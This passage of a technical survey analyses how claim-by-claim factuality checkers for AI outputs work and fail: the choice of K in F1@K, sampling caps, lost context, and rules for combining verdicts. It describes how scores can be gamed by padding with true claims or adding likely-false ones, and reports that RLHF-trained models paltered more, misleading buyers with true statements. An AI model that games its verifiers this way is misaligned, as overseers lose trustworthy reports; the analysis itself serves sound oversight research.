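The finer split raises the score from 0.58 to 0.83 even though the response is the same. Doubling *K* along with the number of claims cancels the effect. A value of *K* is therefore specific to one decomposer, and using it with another can make every model look better or worse.

A model can also raise its expected F1@K by adding a claim that is more likely false than true. While *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), so one more claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1@K. In the first row of the table, that threshold is 29%. Under precision alone, it would be 75%.

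Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and doubt that longer is always better. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0 across six kinds of task, while another averaged 9 sentences and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter responses, which reduced recall.

### How evaluations choose K

Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts per response, taken across all the tested models' responses to a dataset. The median ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact, whose questions call for detailed answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower threshold. *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100, with prompts that ask for as many details and examples as possible.

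The choice of *K* can change scores substantially. *HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at *K* = 64 but 66.4 at *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest precision in these results, 92.8, but scores only 73.5 at *K* = 64.

A median also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues rescored one set of responses with the values of *K* that different groups of models had produced. The untrained model's score on biographies fell from 0.442 at *K* = 5 to 0.331 at *K* = 29. The six models stayed in the same order on biographies, but whether a small lead was statistically significant could depend on *K*. After relevance filtering, one trained model had a significant lead of 0.017 on biographies. Adding another training run to the group raised the median from 20 to 23, and at that value the lead was no longer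 significant.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *K* as the number of supported facts a user wants. This is a better target than the number other models write, but it varies by question, so a single *K* cannot suit a whole dataset. Someone who asks when a bridge opened wants one fact, while someone who asks for its history wants many.

Some researchers adjust *K* to the unit. *ElementCheck* (2026), whose system checks sentences, sets *K* to the average number of verifiable sentences per response for its own score and to the average number of atomic claims for SAFE and VeriScore. Others avoid *K*. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls it "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. Reporting both makes the trade-off visible, but a finer split still raises the count. Liu and colleagues report only precision for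 TriQua because they say choosing *K* adds subjectivity, so their score still rewards brevity.

### Checking only some of the claims

Verification is often the expensive part. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response when it checked claims one after another. An obvious way to save money is to cap the number of claims checked, by taking either a random sample or the first few.

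If a response has *N* claims, *m* of them false, and the overseer checks a random sample of *n*, the chance of missing every false claim is:

$$P(\text{miss all}) = \binom{N-m}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If a verifier checks a random sample of 10 of a response's 50 claims, it will miss a single false claim 80% of the time. If five of the claims are false, even a verifier that makes no mistakes on the claims it checks will miss all five, and pass the response, 31% of the time.

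Random sampling works much better for estimating a model's average precision. If 45 of the 50 claims are true, the samples average 90% true, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation is large for one response but largely averages out over several hundred. The same cap can therefore be reasonable for comparing models but inadequate for approving a single medical answer.

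Checking only the first *N* claims in each text underestimates the error rate, however many texts are checked, because errors are more common later in a text. Min and colleagues found this pattern in the biographies they annotated from all three systems. They suggested that the basic facts at the start, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones.

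Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o's biographies, where precision was 97.1% in the first sentence and 90.8% in the rest. An overseer who checked only the first sentence would find errors at about a third of the rate in the remaining text. They also tested whether early errors cause later ones by making the first sentence false and letting GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2%). They favor the explanation that the model uses its more reliable knowledge first. In support of this, 400 words on a single topic were less accurate than 200 words on each of two topics. If this is right, a first-*N* cap skips the text where the model's knowledge is least reliable.

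Caps are hardest to avoid with AI-written research reports, which may contain hundreds of claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check 40 claims per report in their own fields. Checking one difficult claim could take hours, so the researchers selected claims by importance and risk. This should catch more serious errors than a random sample of the same size if the risky claims are identified correctly, but errors in claims that look minor or safe will probably be missed. The specialists also made mistakes, correctly judging only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers.

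Other evaluations of research reports limit which kinds of claims are checked rather than how many. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores pairs of claims and cited sources, which leaves out every claim without a citation. *DEER* (2025) also looks for the sources of uncited claims elsewhere in the report, but an invented claim with no source there would still seem to fall outside its scope. *ReportBench* (2025) checks uncited statements separately but first removes those it treats as common sense, so a widely shared misconception could pass unchecked. *DailyReport* (2026) uses factual rubrics to extract objective, specific claims, so it can miss errors on points outside the rubrics.

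PerplexityAI, the early search-based system that Min and colleagues studied, did not mainly cite sources for the sentences most in need of checking. It gave citations for 37.6% of its unsupported sentences and 36.0% of its supported ones, so a checker that looked only at cited sentences would have skipped more than 60% of the unsupported ones.

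## What is lost when a unit is read without its context

When an output is split into units, a claim can lose words that the verifier needs to understand it. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a model writing that Quentin Tarantino was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. One of the resulting units is "He was a director". A verifier that sees only this unit can't tell who "he" is, and if it guesses correctly, it will pass the unit even though the original sentence is false.

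Splitting can remove a claim's *referent* (who or what it is about), its *qualifiers* (dates, places or conditions that limit it), its *relation* to other claims, and the *impression* the text makes as a whole.

### Four losses

Pronouns are the most obvious words to lose their referents out of context, but a full name can also be ambiguous. FActScore's verifier rejected the true claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family". Wanner and colleagues point out that the name also fits medieval princes of Galicia and Russia.

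Missing conditions may be more common than ambiguous referents. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. One claim was that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more, but it left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The annotators judged 13% of the claims incomplete. Of these, 51% lacked a condition, 38% had an ambiguous referent, and 6% made a comparison without naming the other side of it. The answers came from only 14 prompts, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that replacing pronouns and completing names would fix fewer than half of the incomplete claims.

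The relation between two claims can also be lost. In the Chuck Norris example, checking the victory and the reputation separately may miss the causal claim. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a deliberately absurd example that joins two true facts: because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million. In the VeriFact study, SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 relations. The annotators counted only relations of time, cause and condition, so the figure excludes lost contrasts, such as an "although".

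When claims are read one at a time, the hardest loss to locate in the text is the overall impression they give. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quote a model-written sales line, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", that leaves out the fund's high risks. The claim can be true and complete in itself and still mislead a customer. They call this use of literally true statements to mislead *paltering*. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. In a simulated shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after training, and it became more damaging to buyers' decisions than empty rhetoric, vague wording or unverified claims. The training rewarded user satisfaction rather than factual precision, so the result is not evidence that claim-by-claim scoring encourages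 paltering, but it does mean that overseers should expect misleading text made of true claims.

### Decontextualization and its cost

The usual remedy is decontextualization, which might turn "He was a director" into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". It is now clear who "he" is, but the unit contains several pieces of information, and one of them is false.

This changes the score of the Tarantino sentence. Splitting alone gives three units: that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing. Two are true. If a model then adds context to each unit, all three mention the 1930s and fail. If the model instead adds context to the sentence before it is split, the result is four units, three of which pass. One of those three, that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, repeats a unit the decomposer had already extracted from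 an earlier sentence.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, proposed two criteria for how much context to add. *Decontextuality* requires the rewritten claim, read alone, to mean what the original claim meant in its text. *Minimality* requires the rewrite to add as little as possible beyond that. They make minimality precise by counting documents. If *M* is the set of rewrites that satisfy decontextuality, and *E(m)* is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*, the best choice is:

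$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

The Swedish footballer Ann Jansson shares her name with other people, so a claim that gives only her name is ambiguous. Adding "the Swedish footballer" identifies her, and most documents about her will confirm that description. Adding her birth date and club also identifies her, but fewer documents mention those details, so a verifier is more likely to reject a true claim for lack of evidence. The formula does not help with false claims, because no document fully supports any version of them.

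Nobody can count all the supporting documents in practice, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the criteria with two prompts. The first has GPT-4 Turbo identify the claim's main subject and judge whether several people or things share that name. If so, the model picks a kind of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or birth year. The second prompt adds that detail to the claim, taking it from the original response. This method clarifies who or what a claim is about, but it has no step for finding a missing condition, so the claim about gold prices could pass through unchanged.

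Gunjal and Durrett built test cases to measure the harm from adding too much context to a claim. In one, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018." A model then wrote evidence that supported the date but did not mention that the album was a compilation. If a checker rejected the longer claim because of that missing detail, the date would wrongly be treated as unsupported. After checking such cases by hand, they found that unnecessary additions caused this failure for 1.7% of the dataset with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. Since they designed the evidence to trigger the failure, these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable to it, not how often ordinary evidence would cause it.

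The benefit was measured on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | Average length in words | Correct, all claims | Correct, supported claims | Correct, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no added context | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
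| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Simpler prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |

Any added context was better than none. The molecular version did best on unsupported claims but still got most of them wrong, and the simpler prompt was more accurate overall. The argument for molecular facts therefore depends on minimality, which Gunjal and Durrett assessed by hand on only 25 claims. They judged 52% of the molecular claims minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simpler one.

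### DnDScore: showing the verifier both versions

If a bare claim says too little and a rewritten one says too much, a verifier could see both. Wanner and colleagues built DnDScore on this idea:

1. A language model splits each sentence into small claims and, in the same call, writes a second version of each claim with context added.
2. The verifier receives a source document, the version with context, and the small claim.
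3. The verifier decides whether the small claim is true, using the longer version only to interpret it.
4. The score is the share of small claims that the verifier marks true.

Keeping a claim separate from its added context helps when that context is wrong. For the claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, the rewriting model added a name that Wanner and colleagues identify as a different wrestler's. FActScore's verifier accepted the bare claim and rejected the rewritten one. When shown both, it accepted the claim. The verifier can also miss errors in the context. It accepted a rewritten claim that described Prince Daniel as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, who is his brother-in-law.

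Wanner and colleagues tested the method on the biographies from their comparison of decomposers, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as part of the verifier.

| Claim the verifier judges | Context beside it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small claim | None | 35.9% |
| Claim with context added | None | 47.7% |
| Small claim | The version with context | 51.6% |

Between the first and last rows, 17% of verdicts changed, almost all from false to true. Only 0.5% of all verdicts changed from true to false. When the verifier judged the longer claims on their own, 19% of verdicts changed, about 16% to true and 3% to false. In another setup, a model added context to each sentence before splitting it, and the verifier saw that sentence beside each claim. This raised the average score to 61.5%.

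The experiment had no human labels for these biographies, so nobody knows how many of the changes were corrections. Many probably were, because the rewrite had replaced a pronoun in nearly half of the changes to true between the short and long claims. But the DnDScore prompt introduces the long claim with "Given the following context", and the long claim normally implies the short one. A verifier that treats the context as established would answer "true" whatever the source document contained. Wanner and colleagues show examples in which the verifier still rejected the claim, so it did not always make this mistake, but a shift so heavily in one direction should still be checked against human labels.

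The VeriFact study found a shift in the opposite direction. When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the revised claims received a different verdict. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted by evidence. The results probably differ because the two studies restored different things. Restoring a name helps a verifier find the right evidence, while restoring a condition or comparison adds a detail that may be wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that incomplete claims make models look more factual than they are. That may hold for explanatory answers like the ones they studied, but the results for biographies suggest it is not a general rule.

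VeriFact automates the repair by having three language models flag incomplete claims and missing relations, then rewriting the claims or adding new ones. On answers chosen because they had many such problems, it reduced the share of incomplete claims from SAFE's 56.7% to 22.5%, and missing relations from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. GPT-4o was both one of the three models and the judge of the results, which could bias the comparison in VeriFact's favor. A version without GPT-4o still reduced the share of incomplete claims to 26.3%.

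### True claims about different people

Chiang and Lee show that true claims can add up to a false biography. They asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

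To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a dataset of 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they gave a model the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, which could be about different people, and asked it to write a biography based on them.

They also changed the metric. *D-FActScore* (the D stands for "disambiguated") works as follows:

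1. A model splits the text into atomic facts, as in FActScore.
2. Annotators or a model group the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Each group is matched to the one Wikipedia person who fits it best.
4. The verifier checks every fact in the group against that person's page alone.

If *A*<sub>*y,i*</sub> is the *i*th group of facts in text *y*, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the page matched to that group, the score is:

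$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i}\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[C_i \text{ supports } a]$$

The only difference from FActScore is that facts about one apparent person can no longer draw support from several real ones. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
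| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully but was worse at keeping the people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The models are old and the names were chosen to be confusing, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary use today, but the flaw in FActScore does not depend on the models.

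An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but measured only about half of Llama's gap, 8.9 percentage points instead of 16.4.

Decontextualization could catch the Hanley error if it identified him as the same person in every claim, since "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is false. But a model that rewrites claims one at a time might link the date to the other Dick Hanley and add "from American football" to that claim. The rewriting would then hide the error by making every unit complete and true. D-FActScore avoids this by identifying who the text appears to describe before checking any claims.

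### True events in a false order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) look at relations between events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing is described first, it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 source texts, all book passages or television transcripts, each with an accurate summary and four lies. To make a lie, GPT-4o mini lists the events in the summary, a program shuffles them, and GPT-4o mini writes a new text one event at a time, as if the events happened in the shuffled order. In the easiest lies, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% are.

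The test measures an evaluator's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen accurate summary higher than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Evaluator | Average AUC | AUC on the hardest lies |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, judging the whole text | 63.5% | 59.2% |
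| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected when the lies and the accurate summaries contain the same events. The same model did better when it judged whole outputs, but its verdicts were still poor. Stronger models may do much better at reading the whole text, but they would not help FActScore much, because none of its units contains the false order of events.

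DoveScore is the fix that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, whose order does not matter, and checks both kinds against the source. A model then puts the correct events in order twice, once following the source and once following the text under evaluation. The score is:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

*S*<sub>*E*</sub> and *S*<sub>*D*</sub> are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, *S*<sub>*EO*</sub> is the share of event pairs in the right order, and *α* is the share of all facts that are events. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, but 7 of the 28 pairs of events are reversed. The text scores 100% on FActScore and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 80%, on DoveScore.

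With the same language model, DoveScore improves on FActScore by almost 15 points. But it is only one point better than giving that model the whole text to judge, and slightly worse on the hardest lies. A lie that reverses a single crucial pair of events would lower the score very little.

### Can enough context restore the meaning?

A defender of splitting could reply that all these failures come from units with too little context. If each claim keeps exactly the meaning it had in the text, as decontextuality requires, checking all the claims should amount to checking the text.

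This reply is largely right about referents and qualifiers, because the missing words are usually somewhere in the output and a better model can find them. The loss of atomicity is also manageable, because DnDScore keeps the context separate from the claim, and Liu and colleagues' TriQua attaches qualifiers that the verifier can mark wrong individually. The remaining issue is how often errors occur.

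A unit such as "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan" is already complete, so adding context is not enough to preserve its relation to other claims. The relation has to become a unit of its own. A prompt in *FECT* (2025), which evaluates AI-written claims about customer service calls, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims, the last of which is that the customer was annoyed specifically about the slow delivery. The extraction procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) likewise restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison.

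These methods work best when the text states the relation. VeriFact, for example, looks for missing relations by finding words in the answer that appear in none of the extracted claims. A MontageLie text implies a false order mainly through the sequence of its sentences, so it contains few such words. Checking every possible relation would take a lot of computation, since 40 claims form 780 pairs. DoveScore can cover all the pairs only because it checks a single relation, order in time, that is fixed in advance.

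Context taken from the output cannot correct a misleading impression. The sentence about the fund's strong returns has a clear subject and no pronoun to replace, but the customer needs to know the risk, which appears nowhere in the output. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that misleading omissions distort the perspective or implication but rarely change the topic, so a relevance check would probably miss them too. *RCMN* (2026) tested models that saw a public message's claim and context but not the fuller evidence. The models could often tell how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, particularly when the answer lay in omitted information.

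An overseer can get the missing information from an outside source. VeriFact's companion benchmark compares each answer with a list of reference facts, so an answer that omitted the fund's risks would score lower on recall if the list included them. But recall normally counts every omission equally, and *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies what groups of AI agents retain from news articles after discussion, found that it matters which facts are lost. Even when many facts survive, losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make them misleading.

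Readers also add conclusions that the text never states. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models shown only truthful posts often accepted rumours the posts did not establish, and that checking for direct support made their judgments more accurate.

That kind of check requires someone to state the conclusion first. An overseer could add "this fund is a safe investment" to the list of units and send it to the verifier. But the overseer has to read the whole answer as a customer would to know that this is the claim to add, and a judge who sees only one contested sub-claim of a debate cannot do that.

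## Combining unit verdicts into one verdict

Once a verifier has judged every unit, the overseer needs a rule for combining the results. Two overseers who agree about every unit can disagree about the whole text if one rejects any text with a single false claim and the other only lowers its score slightly.

### The main rules

Suppose a text has *n* units with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, each between 0 (rejected) and 1 (accepted).

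| Rule | Formula | Assumption about the units |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum s_i$ | All units matter equally, and good ones make up for bad ones |
| Weighted sum | $\sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$ | The same, except that some units matter more |
| Minimum | $\min s_i$ | A text is only as good as its weakest unit |
| Product | $\prod s_i$ | Every unit has to be true, and the scores are independent probabilities |
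| Harmonic mean | $n / \sum (1/s_i)$ | Low scores should pull the result down sharply, but good units can still help |
| All-must-pass | Pass if every $s_i$ reaches a cut-off | One failed unit is enough to reject the text |

Decision theorists call a rule *compensatory* if strength in one place can offset weakness in another, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains. The mean and the weighted sum are compensatory, while the minimum and all-must-pass are not. Rubric graders mostly use a weighted sum. In the standard form given by *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), some criteria have negative weights. The grader divides the sum by the total of the positive weights and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With a weighted sum, a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost points by satisfying easier ones, which is called *compensation*.

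With yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum, the product and all-must-pass are the same rule. They come apart when the verifier gives graded scores:

| Rule | Ten units at 0.95 | Nine units at 0.95, one at 0.05 | Twenty units at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

The product of the unit scores falls as a text gets longer, even if no unit looks weak. That is correct if the overseer wants the probability that the whole text is error-free, but it makes the product a poor way to compare the quality of texts of different lengths. The minimum does not directly depend on length, but it uses only one unit's score, so a single mistake by the verifier can decide the verdict.

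Hu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for this reason and accepted a text if it scored above 0.5. This rule rejects the flawed text in the table, but high scores can still compensate for a low one. For example, a text with 21 units passes if one unit scores 0.05 and the others all score 0.95.

### Ten units and a verifier that is right 95% of the time

Suppose the verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts on ten units, is right 95% of the time on each, and makes its errors independently. Under all-must-pass, a wholly true text passes only if the verifier makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%. A text with one false unit passes only if the verifier misses that unit and accepts the other nine, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 3%. The rule therefore rejects the flawed text 97% of the time.

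Taking the mean gives the flawed text an expected score of (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86, which is above a threshold of 0.8. The last column below shows how informative a pass is if half the texts are wholly true and half have one false unit.

| Rule | True text passes | Flawed text passes | Share of passing texts that are wholly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-pass | 60% | 3% | 95% |
| Mean of at least 0.9 | 91% | 65% | 59% |
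| Mean of at least 0.8 | 99% | 93% | 51% |
| All-must-pass, with a second check of failed units | 98% | 10% | 91% |

With a threshold of 0.8, a pass is almost worthless as evidence that the text has no errors. Raising the threshold to 0.9 does not help much, because one real error and one mistaken rejection have the same effect on the score. (The mean is still a good estimate of how much of the text is true.)

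In the last row, a unit fails only if the verifier rejects it twice. This rule accepts most of the true texts that all-must-pass would have rejected, but it also lets through more flawed ones. The calculation assumes the two checks are independent. If the verifier repeats its mistakes, the figures go back to 60% and 3%.

### What correlated errors change

A verifier's errors on a single text often have a common cause. If a search returns the page of a different person with the same name, the verifier may wrongly reject every claim in a biography. When errors are concentrated in a few texts, more texts have none. With ten units and 95% accuracy on each, the chance that the verifier makes no errors on a true text is 60% if errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if they never do. If a text's score is the mean of its unit verdicts, correlation between errors changes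 how widely scores vary but not their expected value.

This makes it hard to convert an error rate per claim into an error rate per response. In the ChatGPT traffic tests for GPT-5, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, and its responses averaged 7.2 correct claims. If errors occurred independently, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of responses. Some of the gap must come from excluding minor errors, and some may come from errors clustering in the same responses. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

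OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that error rates are far lower when counted by claim than by response, because most answers contain several claims. The two figures for gpt-5-thinking are much closer together, but they count different kinds of error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still reports both measures, which is sensible because neither can be calculated from the other.

An overseer might try to reduce errors by having several models judge each unit. This helps less than the number of judges suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is *ρ*, then *n* judges are worth roughly this many independent votes:

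$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies this formula to a panel of 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8, votes. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding another family helps more than adding another prompt.

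In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When every judge accepts a false unit, it passes whether the panel decides by majority or by unanimity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, counting every vote as independent evidence gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each comparison counted once.

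### How added units dilute an error

The Curie sentence showed that padding can raise factual precision. A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a text has *k* units with an average score of *b*, and its writer adds *m* units with an average score of *a*. The new mean is (*kb* + *ma*) / (*k* + *m*), and subtracting the old mean gives the change:

$$\frac{kb+ma}{k+m}-b=\frac{m(a-b)}{k+m}$$

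Added units raise the mean if they score above the existing average, lower it if they score below, and have no effect if they score the same. Adding two true units to the six in the Curie sentence raises the mean from 5/6 to 7/8, a change of 2 × (1 − 5/6) / 8, or about 0.04. Splitting existing text more finely can have the same effect. If a decomposer divides one true unit into three true units, it adds two true units even though the text hasn't changed.

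A text with one false unit can reach any threshold below 1 if it has enough true units. It needs ten units in total to reach 0.9, twenty to reach 0.95 and a hundred to reach 0.99. For a weighted sum, the same formula holds with total weights in place of *k* and *m*, so adding trivial true units raises the score only slightly if the grader gives them little weight.

The mean favours padding a flawed text, but under the minimum, the product or all-must-pass, an extra unit can never raise the score. These rules favour saying less, even when everything is true. With the 95% verifier, expanding a true text from ten units to twenty cuts its chance of passing under all-must-pass from 60% to 36%.

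### When a panel votes unit by unit

Combining several judges with several units raises a further difficulty, which legal scholars call the *doctrinal paradox*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
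|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion.

In List and Pettit's second example, three employees vote on three premises, and each rejects a different one. Every premise passes by two votes to one, even though all three employees reject the conclusion. Likewise, if three verifiers check a three-claim answer and each rejects a different claim, a majority vote on each claim will pass an answer that every verifier considers false.

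A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It treats all judges alike.
- It treats all propositions alike.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of collective judgments that includes everything those judgments entail.

One way to avoid the problem is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which means no longer treating all propositions alike. A panel does this when it votes on each unit and then applies the all-must-pass rule.

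Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, ask which procedure makes fewer errors. They assume that every judge has the same chance *θ* of being right about each premise and that all the errors are independent. Voting by premise then always does better if wrongly accepting a conclusion is no worse than wrongly rejecting one. With three judges who are right 80% of the time, their model gives these results for two premises:

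| Procedure | Accepts when both premises are true | Accepts when one premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each premise | 80% | 9% |
| Vote on the conclusion | 70% | 7% |

Voting on the conclusion is more cautious, so it suits cases where a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection. With three judges, it is the better procedure when a wrong acceptance is more than *θ*/(1 − *θ*) times as bad. That threshold is four times for judges who are right 80% of the time (*θ* = 0.8) and nineteen times for those who are right 95% of the time.

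Longer texts make the difference larger. A judge who is right 95% of the time on each unit, and rejects a text for a single fault, would accept a wholly true text of twenty units only 36% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a large panel of such judges would nearly always reject the text if they voted on it as a whole, and nearly always accept it if they voted on each unit. Language models make correlated errors, which weakens this argument for voting by unit, because the advantage comes from judges correcting one another's independent mistakes. How often the paradox occurs is also uncertain, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes its practical importance as unclear.

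All these calculations assume that a text is acceptable exactly when every unit is true. No way of counting votes on units will detect a fault that isn't in any single unit, such as a misleading order of events.

### High confidence in each unit

Even one careful judge faces a version of this problem. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines an author who believes every statement in a new book. Because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Makinson tentatively suggests that each can be rational even if the whole set is not.

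If an overseer is 95% confident that each unit is true, and the units are independent, the chance that all of them are true falls below half at fourteen units and to 13% at forty. The overseer can therefore reasonably accept every unit of a long text and still expect the text to contain an error.

To be 95% confident in a whole text of ten independent units, the overseer needs about 99.5% confidence in each. The same level is enough if the units are not independent, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the units' separate chances, here 10 × 0.5% = 5%. A forty-unit text needs about 99.9% confidence in each unit. A report that all forty claims passed therefore means little without an estimate of how often the verifier accepts false claims.

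### When one unit depends on another

The product overstates doubt when units overlap. "Curie won the physics prize in 1903" can be true only if "Curie won the physics prize" is true. If both have a probability of 0.9, the chance that both are true is 0.9, but the product is 0.81 because it counts the same doubt twice. The minimum, 0.9, is correct here. In general, the minimum is the highest possible probability that all the units are true, so it is too high when the doubts are separate.

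The best rule for combining a process reward model's step scores depends on what the scores measure. If people labelled each training step correct or incorrect, a score estimates whether that step is right. If the labels came from having a model continue from each step, a score forecasts whether the solution will reach the correct answer, and each forecast already reflects the earlier steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that multiplying these forecasts makes no sense, and that the last one is the best score for the whole solution.

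The experimental results are mostly consistent. In that paper, the last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for models trained on forecasts, but worse for models trained on judgments of each step. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found a similar pattern. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that the last score worked best. Earlier studies had favoured the minimum, and the paper suggests that the training labels explain the difference.

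*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that taking the mean of the step scores worked slightly better than taking the minimum, but it used the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. These experiments used the scores to choose the best of several solutions, so a rule only had to rank good solutions above bad ones. A rule that does this well can still be unsafe for deciding whether to accept a single solution.

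### When one unit matters far more than the rest

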